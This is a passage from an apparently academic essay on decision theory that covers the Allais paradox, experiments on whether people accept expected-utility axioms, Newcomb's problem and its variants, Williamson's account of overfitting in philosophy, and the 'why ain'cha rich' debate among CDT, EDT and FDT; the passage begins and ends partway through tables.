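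| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| D | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

The agent chooses between A and B, and then separately between C and D. Many people choose A because it makes them rich for certain. They also choose D, because a 10% chance of $2,500,000 looks better than an 11% chance of $500,000. Savage made the same choices.

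No expected utility maximizer can. The 89 tickets from 12 to 100 add the same amount to A as to B, so A is better than B only if

0.11 × U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000) + 0.01 × U(nothing)

Those tickets also add the same amount to C as to D, so C is better than D under the same condition that makes A better than B. Someone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D, whatever the utilities are. The choices therefore violate Savage's version of Independence, the sure-thing principle, under which an agent should ignore any ticket that pays the same whichever gamble they choose.

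Savage convinced himself that his first, intuitive answer had been an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. When he laid the gambles out by ticket, he saw that both choices came down to whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept A and switched from D to C.

This is a case of reflective equilibrium in which the intuition is revised to fit the principle. But the ticket table persuades only someone who already thinks that tickets 12 to 100 don't matter, and Allais thought they could. In the first choice, those tickets are part of what makes A a certainty, so an agent who picks B and draws ticket 1 has given up a sure fortune. In the second choice, the agent will probably win nothing anyway, so drawing ticket 1 would hurt much less. Someone who cares about this difference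 can study Savage's table at length and still choose A and D.

Heukelom's *A history of the Allais paradox* (2014) traces the deadlock to different ideas of what an axiom is. Allais treated each axiom as an exact empirical claim that a single observation could refute, while Savage treated axioms as general characterizations that can survive some cases that don't fit. *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses the case more modestly, to bring out what the axioms imply without trying to dismiss them.

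### Does reflection favour the axioms?

In 1974 Tversky and the psychologist Paul Slovic tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices. People who violated the sure-thing principle then read Savage's case for it, and people who obeyed it read Allais's case against it. When everyone chose again, few people changed their minds, and violating the principle remained the most common pattern.

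The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but a recent replication with 147 people, who were paid according to their choices, had a similar outcome. Before reading the arguments, 60 people violated the principle, and afterwards 61 did. The 60 violators read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to obeying the principle. The other 87 people read Allais's argument, and 33 of them switched to violating it. Reflection therefore changed many people's verdicts without bringing the group as a whole closer to the theory.

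Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion much closer to Savage's. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, first saw general rules, including transitivity and Independence, drawn as diagrams with coloured circles standing for lotteries. For each rule, subjects decided whether a later choice would be determined by the rule or made by themselves. They then chose between real lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and a choice they had made, and could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

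About 85% of subjects accepted each of the six rules, and about 10% accepted rules designed to be their exact opposites. Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. But when subjects saw that they had broken a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes that the subjects had recognized.

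The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 47% is an average over six rules, and Independence does worse than most:

| Rule | Violations | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
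| Opposite of Independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The last two rows come from a follow-up with 500 people online, which also tested the opposite of Independence, a rule meant to be unappealing. People who had accepted this rule changed their choices to fit it just as often as people who had accepted Independence changed theirs. Some of the changes may therefore come from a general willingness to follow a rule one has already accepted. The online data also don't suggest that careful thinkers are especially drawn to Independence. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while people with above-average scores did the two about equally often.

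Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time and found that people corrected themselves more often for the real rule than for its opposite in only two cases. These were transitivity and the rule that someone who would choose A from a menu of A, B and C should also choose A from a menu of just A and B. They confirmed the result for the menu rule with 451 new participants, though the effects were smaller. For some of the other rules, the lack of a difference means little, because hardly anyone had accepted and then broken the opposite rule (for one, there were only seven such violations). For Independence, the online sample was large enough to make the lack of a difference more informative.

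The experiments also differed in what people got to think about. Slovic and Tversky's participants read a reason to break the principle in the very case in front of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects saw an abstract rule and no argument against it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed this. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the real ones look good by comparison, and let people revisit all their choices instead of only the inconsistent ones. They also chose lotteries in which someone might have a reason to break the rule. Here is one of them:

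| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the chance of €9 is 42% in Lottery 1 and 38% in Lottery 2, so Lottery 1 is better by any ordinary standard. But someone who picks Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing and finding out that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose the worse lottery.

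Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if they kept the choice and rejected the rule. Of their 237 subjects' violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional. Only 40% of their subjects initially accepted branch independence, a close relative of the sure-thing principle, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. The two teams explained the rule differently and tested different people, so the gap has several possible causes. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that intuitions about general principles are steadier than intuitions about cases.

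None of this shows that Allais was right, because a person may reject a sound principle even after long thought, just as many people rejected Stein's theorem before they had checked the proof. But the experiments do undermine a common defence of the axioms, that anyone who understood them would want to obey them. That defence has some support for transitivity, but less for Independence. Savage revised his choices when he saw that they violated Independence, but perhaps only a third to a half of the people in the same position have done so.

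### Neal's concrete predictor

Neal, a statistician, has a different explanation for why 57 years of argument about Newcomb's problem have failed. He thinks people are trying to apply common sense to a predictor whose workings nobody has described. He describes a predictor that someone could build and argues that one should then obviously take both boxes.

This predictor sorts people into groups. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which only 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. The groups could depend on something like brain volume or a gene, so that people don't know which one they are in. The predictor always fills box B for the second group, and fills it at random 13.9% of the time for the first. With these numbers, the predictions are right about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. That is far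 above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend one box. With the usual prizes, people's average winnings are:

| | Box B is full | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (80%) | 13.9% of the time | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second group (20%) | always | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 31% of the time | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

Overall, one-boxers get more than three times as much money as two-boxers, but within each group they get $1,000 less. They get more overall only because most of them are in the lucky group, and taking one box doesn't move anyone into it.

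To build such a predictor, someone would have to learn how often each group takes one box when real money is at stake. Neal suggests deceiving many people into thinking that a working predictor has already examined them, then adjusting the advertised accuracy until it matches what the predictor could actually achieve. This would be expensive and unethical, but possible with existing technology. Neal thinks Shafir and Tversky could perhaps have done it. A simple rule based on their participants' earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time, although that figure is probably too high because they picked the rule after seeing the choices.

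EDT and CDT disagree about the boxes only if the contestant does not know too much. In a story Neal discusses, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If she is one, and knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out that box B is empty before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the money, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. The tickle defence makes a similar point about the smoking lesion.

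To connect everyday decisions to the boxes, Neal also introduces a simpler, "impersonal" version of the problem. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma and voting in a large election are closer to this version than to the standard one. Nobody examines an individual voter before an election. Someone who decides to vote learns something about what similar people are probably doing, but doesn't cause any of them to vote. If the voter cares only about the result, and one vote is very unlikely to change it, Neal thinks the voter should stay at home, though he adds that most people have other reasons to vote. Causal thinking comes easily here, but plenty of people feel that "what if everyone like me stayed at home?" is a good question.

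Neal gives a different answer when the predictor is almost never wrong. He argues that such accuracy would require simulating the person's thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends only on how a mind works, not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious too, and someone deciding could not tell whether they were the real person or the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose the agent thinks each possibility is equally likely and cares only about how much money the real person gets. Taking one box then has a 50% chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000, and taking both has a 50% chance of causing a gain of $1,000, so even CDT recommends one box. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, the best plan may be to choose at random. Neal accepts that some people will say this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because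 the choice can affect what is in the box.

One-boxers can use this last result against Neal. The intuition for taking one box is strongest when the predictor is nearly perfect, and there Neal agrees with it. Nozick assumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. If so, Neal's 77% predictor tests the intuition where it was always weak. Neal replies that many people would take one box even at 60%, and Shafir and Tversky's experiment makes that plausible for predictors who are right somewhat more often. But a one-boxer could give up those cases and keep the original one. FDT's followers can do this easily, because their theory already makes the answer depend on whether the predictor models the agent. They would agree with Neal's choice in both scenarios, though they don't need the simulation to be conscious.

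A follower of EDT would object at an earlier step. A person who doesn't know their group can't use the rows of the table that compare people within groups. They do know that people who choose as they are about to choose average $770,000 or $231,000, depending on the choice. Two-boxers will answer that the agent can see that taking both boxes is better in each row, so it doesn't matter which row applies. This is the old argument with a realistic mechanism added. Neal's description probably makes the causal side of it more vivid. But a vivid description can also bias people, and nobody has yet tested whether people who read his version change their minds, let alone whether they judge better.

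### When to trust a verdict

Some features of a case plausibly make judgment more reliable, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Past feedback is the best-supported source of reliable intuitions, and DiGiovanni distrusts verdicts in decision theory mainly because they lack it. Herweg and colleagues report that people usually become more consistent with expected utility theory when they face the same lotteries over several rounds or can revise their choices. However, closer agreement with a theory doesn't necessarily mean that intuitions have become more accurate, and only some of the improvement comes from seeing results. In market experiments, experience has also created new violations of the axioms while removing others.

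Some evidence suggests that people judge better when they can see how a situation works. Shafir and Tversky's participants responded differently when they did not know a move than when they knew it, whichever move it was. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people recognize their own violations of transitivity more easily than violations of Independence because Independence involves mixtures of lotteries, which are harder to think about. This fits the pattern, but they did not vary complexity alone. Neal's claim that a familiar mechanism leads people to the right answer in Newcomb's problem is still supported only by argument.

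The case for using moderate probabilities is also indirect. The Allais choices depend on the difference between certainty and a 99% chance, and they helped inspire theories such as cumulative prospect theory, on which people give special weight to certainties and small chances. If that weighting is a mistake, verdicts about extreme probabilities are suspect, but Savage and Allais disagreed about whether it is. Moderate probabilities also create a problem because, as Neal notes, someone facing a predictor who is right 90% of the time can easily believe they are an exception, which is much harder to believe at 99.99%.

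It seems sensible to want people to know the stakes and care about them. But paying people made little difference to Slovic and Tversky's result, and no experimenter has offered anyone a million dollars.

Bomb has none of these advantages. It involves an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, a predictor whose methods are unfamiliar and a death that nobody can learn from. Intuitions about Parfit's hitchhiker may also be unreliable, even though everyone has made promises and tried to judge whether others would keep theirs. People learned about promises mostly from dealings in which breaking one could damage their reputation, and the case leaves reputation out. A familiar story can therefore prompt an intuition that people developed for a different problem, and a theorist who fits a theory to that intuition may build a mistake into the theory.

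## When does fitting more cases make a theory worse?

A theorist who fits a theory to a mistaken intuition is overfitting, which means matching the data so closely that the theory also matches the errors in them. Scientists have learned to guard against this, but the philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks many of his colleagues have not, because they see little harm in complicating a theory to fit one more case.

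### A curve through every point

Suppose a plant grows 2 centimetres a month for each daily cup of water. A gardener tries one to five cups and misreads the ruler once, writing down 7 instead of 6:

| Cups of water | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded growth (cm) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The straight line with the smallest total squared error is:

growth = (2 × cups) + 0.2

This line misses all five points, but it misses the mistaken one by 0.8 and the others by only 0.2, so the mistake stands out. It predicts 12.2 for six cups, close to the true value of 12.

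A more flexible equation passes through every point:

growth = (2 × cups) + (cups − 1)(cups − 2)(cups − 4)(cups − 5) ÷ 4

The equation predicts growth of 22 for six cups, and 59 instead of 14 for seven. Suppose the gardener now measures the growth for six cups correctly and finds an equation of the same kind that fits all six points. The new equation predicts −1 for seven cups.

Williamson (2023) explains in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* that an equation of this kind with n adjustable numbers, or parameters, can fit any n measurements, right or wrong. If people keep adding parameters as data arrive, the predictions may fluctuate instead of settling down. And since the curve goes through every point, no measurement looks odd enough to make anyone check it for error.

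The number of parameters in a theory is only a rough guide to the risk of overfitting. A wave with three parameters can, at a high enough frequency, pass through points that also lie on a simple curve with four. Scientists would still choose the curve unless they had some reason to expect waves. The deeper problem is when a theory is so flexible that it could have fitted almost any data.

Modern AI systems have enormous numbers of parameters and still predict well, so they may seem to be a counterexample. Williamson answers that they learn from vast and mostly accurate data, and that their makers want predictions more than understanding. A system trained on people's verdicts about thought experiments might predict new verdicts well, but it would not reveal which verdicts were false.

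### Verdicts that nearly everyone gets wrong

If one philosopher misjudges a case, others will usually notice. Williamson worries more about errors that nearly everyone makes. In *Heuristics*, another chapter of the same book, he traces many of these errors to heuristics, quick rules of thumb that usually work.

The persistence heuristic is the assumption that small changes don't matter. If a woman in London takes a step, we assume that she is still in London. We are nearly always right, and we don't have time to keep checking. But the same heuristic makes it seem obvious that removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap. If we start with 10,000 grains and remove them one at a time, we reach the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

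Williamson believes there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap, though nobody can know what it is. If he is right, the heuristic is wrong at just one of the 9,999 steps. Other philosophers have trusted the intuition about each step and changed logic to fit it, for example by letting truth come in degrees between 0 and 1. Williamson considers this overfitting, because it makes logic more flexible to fit an intuition produced by a fallible heuristic.

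Most people find it hard to believe that an exact boundary separates heaps from non-heaps. Greco's *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2025), a review of Williamson's book, calls him "a paradigmatic bullet biter", meaning someone who accepts the strange consequences of a simple theory. But whatever the right theory of heaps is, a heuristic can be right 99.99% of the time and still make a false general claim seem obvious.

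### Twenty cases

Suppose, for illustration, that a decision theorist has intuitive verdicts on twenty cases, and each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. We should then expect two errors. The probability that all twenty verdicts are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a theory adjusted to match all twenty has about an 88% chance of matching at least one mistake. The true theory would contradict two or more of the verdicts about 61% of the time.

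A perfect match is still good evidence for a theory that nobody adjusted. Suppose such a theory matches all twenty verdicts, and its only rival gives the opposite answer in four of the cases. If each verdict independently has a 0.9 chance of being correct, the probability of getting those four verdicts is 0.9⁴ if the theory is true and 0.1⁴ if the rival is. The match therefore favours the theory by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. But if the theorist would have adjusted the theory to match any set of verdicts, the match is no evidence for it.

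The conclusion also changes if the errors share a cause. Suppose the cases fall into groups, each group depends on one heuristic, and each heuristic has a probability of 0.1 of being wrong about its whole group:

| How errors arise | Expected errors | Chance of no errors | Errors, if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2 | 12% | usually one to four |
| Four groups of five cases | 2 | 66% | in fives |
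| One group of twenty cases | 2 | 90% | all twenty |

When the verdicts come from a single shared heuristic, a theory that matches them all probably matches no mistakes. But if the heuristic is wrong, all the verdicts are wrong together and none stands out. Choosing a simpler theory doesn't help. A ruler that always reads 1 centimetre too high would give the gardener five points on a perfectly straight line that is wrong everywhere. More measurements with the same ruler would only make the gardener more confident, so the only remedy is to find the cause of the error.

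Powers gives an example from ethics in *Moral Overfitting*. Kant's principle that we should never treat a person merely as a means applies equally to men and women, yet Kant accepted that husbands were superior to wives. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reasoned, but describes the result as a good principle with an extra clause that fits the prejudices of the time. Consulting more of Kant's contemporaries would have made the clause look better supported.

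Another of Williamson's heuristics could be a shared cause of intuitions in decision theory. People judge "if A, then C" by supposing A and asking how likely C then seems. Someone who judges "if I take only box B, I'll be rich" or "if I cooperate, my twin will too" in this way uses the same probability as EDT. If both intuitions come from this heuristic, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. This is only a conjecture, and the smoking lesion case counts against it. The heuristic also supports "if I smoke, I'll probably get cancer," yet most people think the agent should smoke.

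### What decision theorists can adjust

It is less obvious what the free parameters of a decision theory are. The likeliest candidates are choices about how to describe each case.

To apply CDT, a theorist needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The usual graph of Newcomb's problem has no arrow from the agent's choice to the contents of box B, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Spohn's graph includes an earlier decision that influences the predictor, and CDT then recommends one box. To apply FDT, a theorist must decide which systems count as copies or models of the agent. FDT recommends one box if a predictor who relies on nationality counts as one, and both boxes otherwise. Even EDT's answers depend on what evidence the theorist gives the agent, as in the tickle defence.

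Suppose a theorist makes one such choice in each of twenty yes-or-no cases, and each choice determines the theory's answer. The theory can then match any of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sets of verdicts, so a theorist who looks at the verdicts first can always match them. But if the theorist states a single rule in advance, and other people can apply it to every case and get the same answers, the theorist can't adjust those answers to fit the verdicts.

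A supporter of FDT might reply that the facts determine which systems run the agent's procedure, so nobody is free to choose. Kit Fine defends a theory of meaning in much the same way in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'* (2026). Williamson had objected that one of the theory's basic relations was an extra parameter. Fine answers that the relation is fixed, like the speed of light, so theorists can't change it to suit the data. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson replies that people in the Stone Age did not know the speed of light, and that as long as a constant is unknown, theorists can still fit the data by changing their hypotheses about it. This seems right, and it applies to FDT as long as its supporters have no agreed test for what counts as a copy.

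FDT also requires suppositions about mathematical impossibilities, which give the modeller still more freedom. Greco's *Biting Bullets* illustrates this with a die. An agent learns that the number rolled is prime, so the remaining possibilities are 2, 3 and 5, each with a probability of 1/3. Suppose instead that the agent isn't sure which numbers are prime. We can represent this with twelve possibilities, two for each face, one in which its number is prime and one in which it isn't. Learning that the number is prime then has no automatic consequences for which number it is, so the modeller has to add them by hand and can add any they like.

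Greco concludes that it is better to keep the standard model, even though real people make logical mistakes. Logical induction shows another option, at least in the long run, because its single condition has many consequences that nobody had to add separately. FDT's supporters have no comparable condition for their impossible suppositions.

### Cases invented after the theory

Statisticians often detect overfitting by setting some data aside, fitting a model to the rest, and checking its predictions against the unused data. Powers doubts that this would work in ethics, because it isn't clear which cases to set aside or whether there are enough good ones to spare. A further difficulty in decision theory is that everyone already knows the famous cases.

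A case invented after a theory is complete can serve the same purpose. It is a fair test only if theorists settled beforehand how to describe such cases. Ideally, people also give their verdicts before they know what the theory implies.

CDT has faced something like this test. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s with Newcomb's problem and medical cases like the smoking lesion in mind, so it deserves only limited credit for fitting the smoking lesion. Egan's cases came more than twenty years later, and most people thought CDT got them wrong. Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, compares CDT with EDT and with Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which measures each act against a standard for each state. CDT seems right about the medical cases and EDT about Egan's. Benchmark theory seems right about both, but wrong about other cases.

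A theory that fails a new test can still recover. Joyce's reply to the Psychopath Button, that Paul should consider all his evidence before acting, is a general rule that we can also apply to later cases. A special exception for buttons that kill psychopaths would not explain any other case.

FDT's record looks worse from this point of view. Yudkowsky and Soares already knew Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Parfit's hitchhiker when they set out the theory in 2017, so its success with them counts for less than success with later cases would. Critics then produced Bomb and Procreation, where FDT's answers seem absurd to many people. However, critics look for the cases in which a theory seems worst, so their examples are a poor guide to how often it fails. People's verdicts on new cases can also be wrong, especially when a case is as strange as Bomb. A fairer test would use cases, including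 ordinary ones, chosen by someone with no stake in the result.

### When no theory can fit everything

Sometimes a perfect fit is impossible. Briggs compares decision theories to voting systems. The voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each act, and each has the evidence that choosing that act would provide. Briggs proves that no decision theory can meet two attractive requirements for combining their preferences.

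A simple example in the same spirit shows how such a conflict can arise. An almost perfect predictor has put money in three boxes, depending on which one she expects the agent to take:

| Predicted choice | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | nothing | $200 |
| B | $200 | $100 | nothing |
| C | nothing | $200 | $100 |

Suppose a theory must rank box A above box B whenever the self who takes A and the self who takes B both prefer A, regardless of what any other self prefers. The self who takes A expects $100 in A and nothing in B. The self who takes B expects $200 in A and $100 in B. Both prefer A, so A must rank above B. By the same reasoning, B must rank above C, and C above A, which no ranking can satisfy. EDT avoids this cycle by valuing each box at $100, but it then violates the requirement, because it ranks A and B equally even though both selves prefer A.

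One can reject the idea that the views of future selves should count in a decision. That idea relies on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's advice to "choose for the person you expect to become once you have chosen". A causal decision theorist can reply that Paul should act on the evidence he has now, not on evidence he would get only by pressing the button. But anyone who finds both requirements compelling will find fault with every theory, and adding parameters won't help.

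### When a counterexample should win

If a theory doesn't have to fit every verdict, we need a way to decide which ones it may contradict. *What Good are Counterexamples?* (Weatherson 2003) discusses this using the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases against that theory. In one, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the person who gets the job has ten coins in their pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

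Philosophers spent decades adding clauses to deal with such cases, and each new version met new counterexamples. Weatherson suggests that the original theory might have been right after all, though he adds "perhaps not likely". He judges a theory by how well it fits intuitions about cases, whether its general consequences are acceptable, whether it uses theoretically important concepts, and how simple it is. A counterexample counts less against a theory if the intuition is weak, if the case is far-fetched, or if we can explain why people would be misled.

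One of Weatherson's examples is prospect theory, which psychologists designed to describe how people choose. Its predictions depend on which outcome a person treats as neutral. Suppose someone receives $1,000 and must choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. Someone else receives $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both are choosing between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, yet many people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second. As a theory of good decisions, prospect theory would fit more intuitions than expected utility theory. Weatherson still thinks we should reject it, because how good a choice is should not depend on how someone describes it.

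He also thinks we should reject a theory that contradicts nearly all our intuitions, even if it is very simple. An example is the theory that people know every truth as long as they exist.

Williamson agrees that we shouldn't ignore the data, and he does not defend justified true belief. He says that to dismiss Gettier's cases, someone would have to identify the heuristic responsible, show independently that people use it, show that it produces these verdicts, and explain why "knowledge" nevertheless means justified true belief. He knows of no promising attempt. The justified true belief theory also has other problems. For example, we say that animals and small children know things, although it seems odd to ask whether their beliefs are justified. Gettier's cases are convincing partly because other considerations support the same conclusion. Weinberg notes in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*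 that David Lewis thought Gettier might have produced one of the few conclusive refutations in philosophy.

Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt to explain away the intuition about transparent boxes would fail Williamson's test, because they suspect a source of the error but don't show that it misleads people.

Williamson's earlier work defends counterexamples even more strongly. He argued that a person's evidence is what they know, and that nobody can know something false. If we know that the agent should smoke, then a theory that implies the agent should refrain is false, however simple it is. In his book on overfitting, he uses the term "data" instead, and data can be false. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025), a discussion of Greco's review, praises Greco for pointing out the tension. The two views are consistent, because we can know some verdicts without always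 being able to tell which ones. But it follows that simplicity should count most where we have least claim to know the verdict.

Another commenter objected to dismissing widespread and stable patterns of judgment as mistakes, at least in the study of language, where researchers can check these patterns with people who have no stake in any theory. By this standard, defenders of CDT need to explain the near-agreement about the Psychopath Button, while the divided verdicts on Newcomb's problem are less of a challenge to any theory.

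Philosophers also disagree about how much simplicity should count. Powers would use it only to choose between models that are otherwise equally good. In the plant example, the straight line fits the data worse than the curve does, so someone following this rule would need new measurements before choosing the line. Such measurements are easy to get for plants but not for ethics or decision theory. Williamson's advice to give simplicity somewhat more weight seems better, though he has no formula for how much.

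Extra complexity can also be worth having. Around 1960 the philosopher Saul Kripke added possible worlds to the models that logicians used, and researchers soon found uses for them in linguistics, computer science and economics. FDT's idea of a decision procedure that runs in several places would gain similar support if it explained much beyond the cases that prompted it.

People also do not have to accept the best theory currently available. A third commenter imagines a geometer who doubts one of Euclid's axioms but knows no other geometry. The geometer can reasonably suspend judgment until someone develops an alternative. Egan similarly suspended judgment after rejecting CDT.

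## Can counting winnings replace intuitions?

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000, and people who take two usually leave with $1,000. Nobody disputes this, and counting the money requires no intuition about rationality. If the better decision theory were the one whose followers end up richer, theorists could rank CDT, EDT and FDT much as statisticians rank estimators by expected squared error.

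### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have taunted two-boxers with this question since the 1970s. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version of the argument by Ahmed and the philosopher Huw Price:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays more on average than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

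Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

Causal decision theorists accept that one-boxers win more on average but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. When a typical two-boxer chooses, box B is already empty, so the two-boxer takes $1,000 rather than nothing. A typical one-boxer takes $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 is available. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replies that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, imagines a two-boxer who decides that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. By that measure, presumably, the two-boxer gains $1,000 each time and the one-boxer gives it up.

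Lewis did not expect his reply to persuade one-boxers. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined a predictor who announces that she will leave the million only for people she expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. Such a predictor is impossible. If taking one box were irrational, she would leave the million for one-boxers. Taking one box would then be strong evidence of getting the million, so EDT would recommend it. The same contradiction arises if taking both boxes is irrational. If the two choices were tied, neither would be irrational, so she would never leave the million. Taking both would then be better by $1,000, so the choices would not be tied.

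At the moment of choice, then, a follower of EDT can never expect the option they consider irrational to be the one that comes with riches, whereas a follower of CDT facing Newcomb's boxes expects exactly that. Lewis concluded that the two sides are at a "standoff", because two-boxers can consistently hold that the money proves nothing and one-boxers can consistently deny it. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, also holds that the argument does not settle the debate over CDT.

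### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection to Lewis's reply. They grant that anyone can invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of choosing the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor rewards everyone who follows this rule and punishes everyone else, its followers will do well, but that is no reason to adopt it. A two-boxer can say that Newcomb's problem favours EDT and FDT in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we know the alphabetical rule is bad because it does badly in most other problems, and that the smoking lesion is similar evidence against EDT. Without such evidence against FDT, calling its winnings a reward for irrationality assumes the point in dispute.

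They also think the two predictors differ, because the alphabetical predictor responds to how people reach their decisions, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will decide. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem, including through predictions of it. Suppose a predictor pays $1,000,000 to anyone she expects to press button A instead of button B. This problem is fair because the money goes to anyone who predictably presses A, whether or not they follow the alphabetical rule. It would be unfair to scan people's brains and fine those who follow CDT, or to pay people now for what they would do in some other problem.

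Yudkowsky and Soares report that they could not construct an "intuitively fair" problem in which FDT loses to a rival. They need the word "intuitively" because, as they acknowledge, the definition of a fair problem has a gap. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT follower and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, yet the FDT follower is always punished, while followers of other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this unfair and say that a proper comparison would have the CDT follower play against a copy of a CDT follower. But they don't know how to find the matching game for every problem, so somebody still has to judge which problems are fair.

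A causal decision theorist may disagree. In Newcomb's problem, the people who will take one box are also the people who will turn down a free $1,000, so the predictor can be described as rewarding a choice or as penalizing anyone who chooses by causal effects. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending FDT, considers Newcomb's problem unfair for this reason, unlike an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, holds that a problem is acceptable as long as its payoffs make no essential reference to the agent's theory. Newcomb's problem passes, since the predictor would also pay someone who took one box out of superstition. That seems right about the predictor's rule, but a two-boxer can accept it and still deny that success in such problems is the measure of rationality.

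The forum post separately argues for leaving out unfair problems because they cancel out. In "Newcomb's Revenge", a predictor pays $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, while in "Newcomb's Apology", a predictor pays it to people who would take only one. Both predictors also offer everyone a free $1,000.

| Problem | FDT follower | CDT follower |
|---|---|---|
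| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Revenge and Apology have equal weight, their effects cancel and FDT wins because of Newcomb's problem. But CDT wins if the weight of Revenge exceeds that of Apology by more than 0.999 times the weight of Newcomb's problem. The post rules this out by appealing to symmetry. As with the principle of indifference, someone has to decide which possibilities mirror each other.

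Average winnings also depend on which occasions are counted. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a program sends the victim a blackmail letter and then publishes a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only when she expects payment, but she wrongly expects it from 0.09% of people who would refuse. People who would pay always get blackmailed and lose $1,000. People who would refuse lose an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900. FDT therefore implies refusing, even for someone who has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer made a mistake. (If her error rate were above 0.1%, FDT would imply paying.) But among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so an equally correct count of winnings favors paying.

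### A game that EDT loses

Followers of EDT have made the most use of the argument from riches, and Weatherson turns it against them. In his game, a Chooser plays against a Demon who is extremely good at predicting strategies. A fair coin lands where only Chooser can see it. Chooser announces "Up" or "Down", and the Demon then guesses how the coin landed. The Demon gets 1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. Chooser's payoffs are:

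| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
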